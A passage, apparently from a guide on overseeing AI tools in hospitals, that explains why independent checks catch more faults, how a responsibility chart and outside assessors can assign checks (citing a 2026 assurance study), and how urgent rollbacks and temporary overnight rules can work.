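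Checks work best together when they test for different things. Suppose a second clinician catches 70% of faults and so does the automatic gate. If they miss faults independently, only 9% get past both (0.3 × 0.3), but if they miss the same faults, 30% get through and the second check adds work without catching anything more. A third clinician from the same department may therefore be less useful than a developer, or a nurse from the ward that receives the patients.

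The hospital also has to name who does each check. Otherwise everyone may assume, like the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed, that someone else will do it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chart of each group's responsibilities at every stage, from the first idea to monitoring. Outside assessors then interview people about whether they did their part. The researchers tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and six specialists gave their opinions. The early results were encouraging, but longer and larger studies are still needed to show whether such assessments prevent harm.

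Some corrections are too urgent for a week's trial. One person on duty should be able to restore the previous version at once, as with the legal chatbot. A new rule written during the night could take effect after one colleague's approval and expire the next day unless the usual reviewers confirm it.
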